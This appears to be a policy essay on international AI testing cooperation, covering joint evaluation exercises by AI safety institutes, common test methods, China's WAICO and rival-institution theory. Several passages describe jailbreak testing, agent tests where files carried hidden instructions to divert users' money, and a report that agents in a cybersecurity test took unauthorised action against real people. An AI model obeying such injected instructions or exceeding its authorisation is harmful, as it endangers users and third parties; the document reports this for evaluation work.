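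The reading test produced a different kind of disagreement. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one, though nobody had made an error. The Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time improving their instructions, while the others gave basic instructions. The American score is closer to what a skilled user could get from the model. A law requiring extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 would apply to this one under the American test but not under the other two. Institutes must therefore agree on what they want to measure as well as on the software settings.

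### When the judge is another model

In the later exercises, someone had to decide whether a response was harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes did this in the second exercise. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated most of these into nine other languages. A third AI model judged the responses, and people who knew the languages then checked its judgements.

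Human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses on average and 73.7% of the other's. Protection was usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The AI judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. These disagreements most often involved responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. For example, one user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the user.

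Reviewers' standards also depended on where they lived. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, under which some prompts no longer described misuse. Even an exactly translated prompt can therefore test something different in another country.

The third exercise moved from testing conversation to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of private data. In some, the agent had a harmless job such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. An agent passed if it ignored or refused the hidden instruction, but failed if it also refused the harmless job. The testers simulated the agents' tools to avoid real damage.

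Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that AI judges in this exercise disagreed with people in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated scoring seems less reliable for agents than for conversation, though the tasks and judges had also changed.

Some countries took part without running tests. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. In the published records, neither Kenya nor Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues caution that the records may be incomplete and do not show whether the two countries chose this role. But if Kenya cannot repeat a test, it has to trust the institutes that can, and may then share the Network's conclusions but not its testing practice.

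### What the members agreed

In February 2026 the Network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. This work followed the San Diego meeting, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The first full method came in July, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new acronym, NAAIMES. It advises outside evaluators on how to run existing tests that a computer can score.

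One of its main recommendations is to keep some questions hidden until the end. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use three to explore how the model behaves, 75 to improve the instructions and the remaining 22 for the final score. If the evaluator used the same questions for improving the instructions and for the final score, the instructions could end up suiting only those questions. Evaluators should also record the exact model version, the settings and whether safeguards were on, and compare an AI judge with human reviewers on a sample. These steps would have made both disagreements of 2024 much easier to explain.

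NAAIMES leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and how to interpret results. It also refers evaluators elsewhere for the difficulties of testing agents. These omissions cover much of what worries governments. UK AISI expects the next guidance to pay particular attention to agents. UK AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, which suggests why they need that attention.

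The method also sets no rules for which models need testing or what result should delay a release. CSIS saw this as an advantage of common measurement, because governments could measure models the same way and still choose different limits, as they do for cars and aircraft. That makes agreement possible among countries with different policies, but it also requires no member to give anything up. The Network has made progress on a coordination problem, but its work has not reduced the temptation to skip tests.

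### After the American election

The change of US government in January 2025 is a natural experiment because one founding member's priorities changed while the Network and its membership stayed the same. Researchers can compare conditions before and after the change.

| | Before January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American role in joint tests | Co-led the first and ran models | Comments on part of the second; absent from the third |
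| Joint tests | One | Two, the last in July 2025 |
| Leadership | United States as chair | Britain as coordinator from December 2025 |
| Common method | Early discussions | Agreed points in February 2026; guidance in July |
| American membership | Founding member | Still listed in July 2026 |
| British–American testing | Joint tests of new American models | Continues, including on a Chinese model |

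In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain's institute changed only one word in its name and kept testing frontier models for severe risks.

A sceptic could conclude that the Network now coordinates in name only. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant. Adan and colleagues found no further exercise published up to October 2026, although frontier models had changed a great deal since.

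But American specialists remained involved in the common work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, announced the agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The Network's July method refers evaluators to a NIST draft at almost every stage. The United States thus stopped leading the joint tests, but its draft became the main basis of the Network's method. This fits both Krasner's finding that powerful states get the common rules they prefer and the American wish to spread its own standards without accepting global governance.

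The US and British institutes also continued to test models together. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the two institutes had found in their systems. The institutes later assessed the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models. These tests may matter more than the Network's larger exercises, because they involve the two institutes with the closest ties to frontier developers.

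The timing suggests that the election caused the smaller American role, but it is weaker evidence about why the joint tests stopped. Japan co-led the language tests in February 2025 and ran some itself. The record of the July exercise lists only translation, review and analysis as Japan's contributions, although the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* names Japan as one of the leaders. Japan had not rejected international AI governance, so an institute's role can shrink for other reasons. Joint tests take months of staff time, and members may have decided to write up their lessons before starting another. Joint testing across the whole Network can fairly be called nominal since July 2025, though that word is too harsh for the members' exchange of methods.

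Money may also explain why Britain took over. The figures below are public funding announcements converted roughly into US dollars at 2025 rates.

| Institute | Announced funding | Approximate amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million a year | $88 million |
| US | $10 million in 2024 | $10 million |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | $8 million |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | $7 million |
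| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | $5 million |

On these figures, the British institute had almost nine times as much money as the American one. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the American institute can also get help from other agencies, such as the Energy Department's laboratories. The gap opened under President Biden, when both governments supported AI safety work. Congress was already reluctant to pay for the American institute, so the change of president cannot explain its small budget.

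### China's counterpart outside the Network

China is not a member of the Network. In 2024, Adan and colleagues suggested that Chinese scientists or university centres could join as associates or observers if the United States and its allies did not want to admit the Chinese government. The Network has not announced such an arrangement.

In February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It connects existing universities and research centres, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. In a 2025 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest attributed its creation largely to senior figures such as the policy scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who knew the foreign debate well and wanted China to have a body that could take part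 in it. They found that the association mainly represented China abroad and had no testing operation like Britain's.

This is some evidence that institutions in one country can shape those in another, even a rival. Once other countries had safety institutes, Chinese experts could argue that China needed one to take part in the discussions, and nobody had to persuade Beijing to accept a treaty. Something similar may have happened among the Network's members. France set up its institute about two months after the San Francisco meeting, and Australia announced one a year after it. Von Stein found that the IMF did much of its work before governments signed, and the Network may have influenced governments by giving them a reason to build an institute.

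China also had its own reasons. In July 2024, seven months before the association appeared, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. The foreign institutes may therefore explain the association's form and timing better than they explain Chinese concern about the risks. The association represents China at meetings, but that does not prove that Chinese laboratories test the same way as foreign ones.

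For now, China's absence matters less for models whose weights are public. Britain and the United States could test Kimi K3 without Beijing's permission because anyone can download it. They would need a Chinese partner to compare methods or examine an unreleased Chinese model. Chinese evaluators could adopt the Network's common method without joining, because it is public, but they would have had no part in writing it.

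### Companies, customers and Brussels

Common testing practice may come from companies and markets rather than from international institutions. A developer that sells the same model in 50 countries would rather run one set of tests than 50, and its customers may prefer a supplier that can prove its products are safe.

The timing of companies' safety frameworks suggests that the AI summits helped spread a practice some companies had already begun. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its AI and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. Governments then took up the idea at Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the time of the Paris summit. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft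 and xAI all did so in the days around that deadline, which is hard to explain without the summits. The 16 included Zhipu, a Chinese developer. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, made broadly similar commitments through a national industry alliance.

Adan and colleagues wanted the Network to help companies and governments agree on what a good framework contains. The Network chose a narrower subject, automated tests, so each company still sets its own limits and decides when it has crossed them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause makes sense for the company, but it also means that the practice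 is most likely to weaken when following it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

CSIS hoped that customers would reward safer models, as car buyers have rewarded good crash-test results. In the United States, buyers can compare new cars because a government agency tests them all in the same way and rates them out of five stars, and manufacturers use good ratings in their advertising. AI customers have no comparable rating. American law also sets minimum safety standards for every car, so customer demand is not the only pressure on manufacturers.

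Standards bodies are another route, and they include both leading powers. The American and Chinese national standards bodies belong to a joint AI committee run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A draft generally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so neither country has a veto. In December 2023 the two organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can obtain a certificate and show it to customers anywhere. The certificate confirms that the company has procedures for dealing with risk, but it does not limit a frontier model's capabilities.

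The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework, assess severe risks and report to the EU's AI Office when they put a model on the market. They must normally also let independent evaluators test the model. NAAIMES notes that the code requires tests to be valid and reproducible, so an evaluator who follows the Network's method would already have some of the evidence the EU wants.

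Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among 26 companies on an early list of the code's signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act if it sells its models in Europe, and it has to show in some other way that it complies.

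| Channel | Why a developer might comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network method | Credible results that other countries understand | Advice only; covers few tests of severe risks |
| Company frameworks | Reputation; a promise to governments | The company can change its own rules |
| ISO standards | Customers may ask for a certificate | Certifies procedures, not safe models |
| EU code and AI Act | Access to the European market | Limited reach over models not sold there |

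Companies supplied many of the practices that later appeared in the code, so the market explanation accounts for much of its content. It explains less well why a reluctant company would follow those practices. The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. Because rivals face the same law, a company that finishes its tests before launching in Europe has less reason to fear losing European customers to one that skips them. European law cannot remove that fear in the American or Chinese market.

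## Judging the effect of rival organisations

Many governments did not help write the EU's code or the Network's test method. A government that dislikes an international body's rules can join the body and obstruct it, leave it, take the subject to a friendlier body, or start a new one, as China did in July 2026.

### What dissatisfied states can do

A government can easily obstruct a body that works by consensus. Leaving is a stronger protest, but the government then loses its say. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, in 1984 and returned only in 2003.

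Moving a negotiation to another organisation works if the dissatisfied government has more leverage there. In the 1980s, the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyrights, but developing countries resisted at the World Intellectual Property Organization. The rich countries moved the issue to world trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange, and by 1994 they had most of what they wanted. Founding a new organisation usually takes more effort than using an existing one, because the founders have to recruit members, hire staff and pay for it.

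Julia Morse and Robert Keohane studied the last two strategies in a 2014 article, *Contested Multilateralism*. They use the term when an institution already has a mission and settled rules, a dissatisfied coalition shifts its efforts to another institution, and the second institution's rules conflict with the first's or change them significantly. In one of their cases, Germany and other governments decided that the International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power, and founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009. The older agency has since paid more attention to renewables, and the two signed a cooperation agreement in 2012.

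In a 2004 article on plant genetic resources, Kal Raustiala and David Victor described how international bodies accumulate into what they called a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. A 1983 undertaking at the Food and Agriculture Organization treated seeds as a common heritage that any breeder could use. The biodiversity convention of 1992 gave each state control over the genetic resources on its territory, and the trade agreement of 1994 required countries to protect new plant varieties. Governments sometimes created such conflicts between rules on purpose, by getting a rule adopted in one body to force a change in another.

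### When a second body does harm

The five states from the testing example can show when a rival organisation weakens a norm. Their ideal levels of strictness are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9, and the three keener states have formed a club with a rule of 8. The two outsiders might then found their own organisation with a rule of 2, the most that the less willing of them will accept. This rival does some good, because two states that had no rule now have a weak one.

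The state that wants 5 could change this result. Its ideal is 3 points from either rule, so it could switch in return for a small benefit, such as cheap computing power. If it can belong to both organisations, it can take the benefit and still follow the stricter rule.

| Arrangement | Total strictness |
|---|---|
| Club of three only | 24 |
| The two outsiders found their own body | 28 |
| The state that wants 5 switches to it | 22 |
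| The state that wants 5 belongs to both | 28 |

A second organisation does the most harm when it draws members away from a stricter rule. Pressure on countries to choose one side can cause this even if the second organisation never asks them to leave the first.

### Who joined WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). No other country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement. According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), they included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* matches these numbers, and its African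 and Asian countries include Kenya, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories.

China is the only member with leading frontier developers. The United States is absent, as are Britain, France, Canada and South Korea, which also have well-known AI companies. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* notes that no major Western democracy joined.

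Membership does not follow alliances exactly. Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan all signed, although the United States formally designates each a "major non-NATO ally". North Korea, China's only treaty ally, was not among the founding 29 or the eight that followed in July. India also stayed out, although it belongs to the BRICS group with China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. According to Ludovika, a Hungarian site, one reason was the membership of Pakistan, India's rival and a major buyer of Chinese weapons. India had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, in February. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* presents WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica.

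### What the organisation is for

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) that the agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

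Other members' governments have been more specific. According to the Russian news agency Interfax, Moscow lists the main functions as making technical standards more consistent, helping different systems work together and encouraging open-source development. In a notice reported by Zakon.kz, the Kazakh government refers to common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only. Military AI is therefore outside WAICO's scope, as it is outside the UN Scientific Panel's.

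| Feature | What governments and the press have said |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | Shanghai |
| Signatories | 29 in July 2026; 38 by August |
| Safety | A general aim; no test, threshold or reporting duty mentioned |
| Organs and voting | Not described in the governments' announcements |
| Funding and secretariat | Not described in the governments' announcements |
| Entry into force | 26 November 2026, according to one Russian report |

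The missing items matter because members may find it hard to criticise a Chinese developer if China pays most of the budget and supplies most of the staff. A consensus rule would let China block such criticism regardless of who pays. According to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, so anyone assessing WAICO can look for the clauses on voting and money.

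The date of entry into force also comes from Klerk.ru, which gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

Since July, the members' visible work has been legal. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He promised to keep working to make WAICO operational, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. The newspaper Izvestia reported Russia's acceptance on 18 November. By Guo's account, China was still setting up WAICO in November, although some press reports had called it operational in July.

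### What China and the critics see in it

Xi Jinping said that WAICO responds to developing countries' calls and unites others in advancing AI development and governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", and he objected to governments stretching national security to restrict it. The Indian Express' *In China’s creation of new global AI body* interprets the project as a Chinese bid to lead AI governance.

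Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. If only WAICO's other 37 signatories shared them, each would get about 27 places a year. That could help a small ministry, but it would not give a country the staff to test frontier models. China made the promise, and WAICO may not be the body that carries it out.

Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023, and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. That principle favours the many African and Asian governments in WAICO, but it also supports keeping the main talks at the UN, which has far more members.

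A former official who oversaw UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics was less welcoming. In Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, she called WAICO a turning point, but not the one the world needs. Her main concern is that governments still lack rules and institutions that can contain AI's risks. She also criticised the Western-led alternatives. The Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts, is supposed to be open but requires new members to endorse principles they may have had no part in writing.

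That complaint helps explain WAICO's appeal, and so does the focus of existing bodies. A June study, cited by AI Central, compared WAICO with fifteen of them and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put economic development at the centre of its work. A government that mainly wants computers and trained staff could reasonably join WAICO without rejecting anyone's safety rules.

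WAICO is so far only a weak case of contested multilateralism under Morse and Keohane's conditions. A dissatisfied coalition has created a new institution, but no existing AI body has strict worldwide rules that WAICO could challenge, and WAICO's known aims do not conflict with the Network's test method. China is contesting Western leadership more than any particular rule.

Rival organisations could conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If WAICO encourages developers to release their models, it may support a release that a safety institute wants to delay, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, so the Chinese government may not always support open releases.

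The American response could do as much to divide countries as WAICO itself. In August, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. The report is unconfirmed. If sent, the letter would put those countries in the position of the state that wants 5 and has to choose.

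### An American-led body with China in it

In 2026, an OpenAI executive proposed nearly the opposite, an American-led body that would include China. Its main advantage over WAICO is that it would include both countries with leading frontier developers. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than two, and a company that helps design an organisation may get rules that suit it.

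Neither government has an obvious reason to accept the proposal. China wants the UN at the centre and would probably object to American leadership, much as Washington objects to Chinese leadership. An American-led body might reassure Kratsios about control, but it would still need some authority over American companies to be of much use. Judging by his earlier statements, the administration would therefore probably be unenthusiastic unless the body did little more than exchange information.

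### How the Asian infrastructure bank turned out

In 2013 China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), and many people feared it would split development lending into rival blocs. American officials urged allies to stay out and questioned whether the bank would respect the World Bank's standards. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The AIIB opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. The United States and Japan still have not joined.

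| | World Bank's main lending arm | AIIB |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shareholder | United States, about 16% of votes | China, about 26% of votes |
| Votes needed to amend the founding treaty | 85% | 75% |
| Can the largest shareholder block this alone? | Yes | Yes |
| Board of directors | Lives and works in Washington | Members live elsewhere and meet periodically |
| President | By custom an American | Chinese so far |

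When China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), it copied the World Bank's veto for the largest shareholder, a feature it might have been expected to criticise. Both banks' boards usually decide by consensus, so voting shares are a better guide to each country's power than recorded votes. The AIIB gives Asian countries a larger share than the World Bank does. Its board does not sit permanently at headquarters, which leaves more daily decisions to its president. Its environmental and social rules closely resemble the World Bank's.

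The political scientist Jeffrey Wilson argued in a 2019 article that the AIIB changed during the negotiations. China first planned a smaller bank that it would dominate. As more countries joined, China accepted a more conventional design because it wanted recognition as a responsible leader. Three of the AIIB's first four loans, in June 2016, went to projects it co-financed with established development banks. India became its largest borrower despite its rivalry with China. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the AIIB put its business with Russia and Belarus on hold, although Beijing opposed sanctions.

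Jing Qian, James Vreeland and Jianzhi Zhao reported a less reassuring finding in a 2023 article. Developing countries that had helped found the AIIB afterwards took on about 22% fewer World Bank infrastructure projects. The two banks could have similar rules and still compete for the same borrowers.

Competition from China had also weakened the World Bank's conditions before the AIIB existed. Diego Hernandez studied loans to African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached about 15% fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Some of the missing conditions may have been useless or harmful, so fewer conditions did not necessarily mean worse loans. But the result shows that a government with another source of help can bargain for weaker rules.

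Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones raised a different objection in 2018, arguing that the AIIB was a small part of Chinese overseas lending and that most of it came from China's own state banks under looser rules. An outsider who judged China's lending by the AIIB alone would have been too optimistic. Outsiders could make the same mistake about AI if WAICO publishes respectable principles while Chinese companies and ministries do the important work elsewhere.

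WAICO also lacks the reasons the AIIB had to adopt familiar standards. The AIIB needed to borrow from international investors, and by 2017 it had obtained the highest credit rating from all three main agencies. European governments joined early enough to influence its rules, and it hired experienced staff from older banks. WAICO has no large group of rich democracies among its founders and does not need to sell bonds. The closest equivalent would be pressure from buyers, if Chinese companies wanted to sell frontier models in Europe and needed safety evidence that European regulators would accept.

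### Signs of convergence or division

| Sign | Converging | Splitting into blocs | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Both sides measure a model in the same way | Results that nobody can compare | The Network's method is public; WAICO has no known method |
| Mutual recognition | A regulator accepts the other side's results | Developers repeat every test | No known US–China arrangement |
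| Members | Countries take an active part in both | Countries have to choose | Some overlap; reported American pressure to choose |
| Technical standards | Both use standards from ISO and the IEC | Each bloc writes its own | Both powers take part in ISO and IEC work; WAICO's plans are unclear |
| Supplies | Buyers can mix chips and models from both | A supplier requires loyalty to its bloc | American chip controls and Pax Silica |

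Overlapping membership is the most encouraging sign. Kenya belongs to both the Network and WAICO, and its president and South Africa's both signed the Finland–Norway call for control of frontier models. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement two years later. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both the Global Partnership on AI and WAICO. However, none of these countries has a leading frontier developer, so they can carry ideas between the groups but cannot make the main companies adopt them.

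Mutual recognition would be stronger evidence because a regulator that accepts foreign results takes a risk. The EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of most medicine factories, so a dangerous fault missed by one would embarrass both. AI regulators in the United States and China do not trust each other in this way. They could begin by accepting each other's results on less sensitive tests, such as how well a model follows instructions in different languages, and leave tests of weapons knowledge for later.

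A complete split in technology seems unlikely. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can restrict the supply of hardware, but software crosses borders too easily for the split to be complete. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 are an example of software crossing borders. But two blocs could use the same model and still disagree about which safeguards it needs.

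Convergence could also make AI less safe if WAICO and Western bodies competed for members by demanding less of them. Anyone comparing their rules should therefore check how much the rules require as well as how similar they are.

Kenya may offer an early test. If its officials use the Network's method in a WAICO training programme, countries that had no part in writing the method could adopt it as a common practice. If the United States makes Kenya choose between the Network and WAICO, the Network could lose its only African member.
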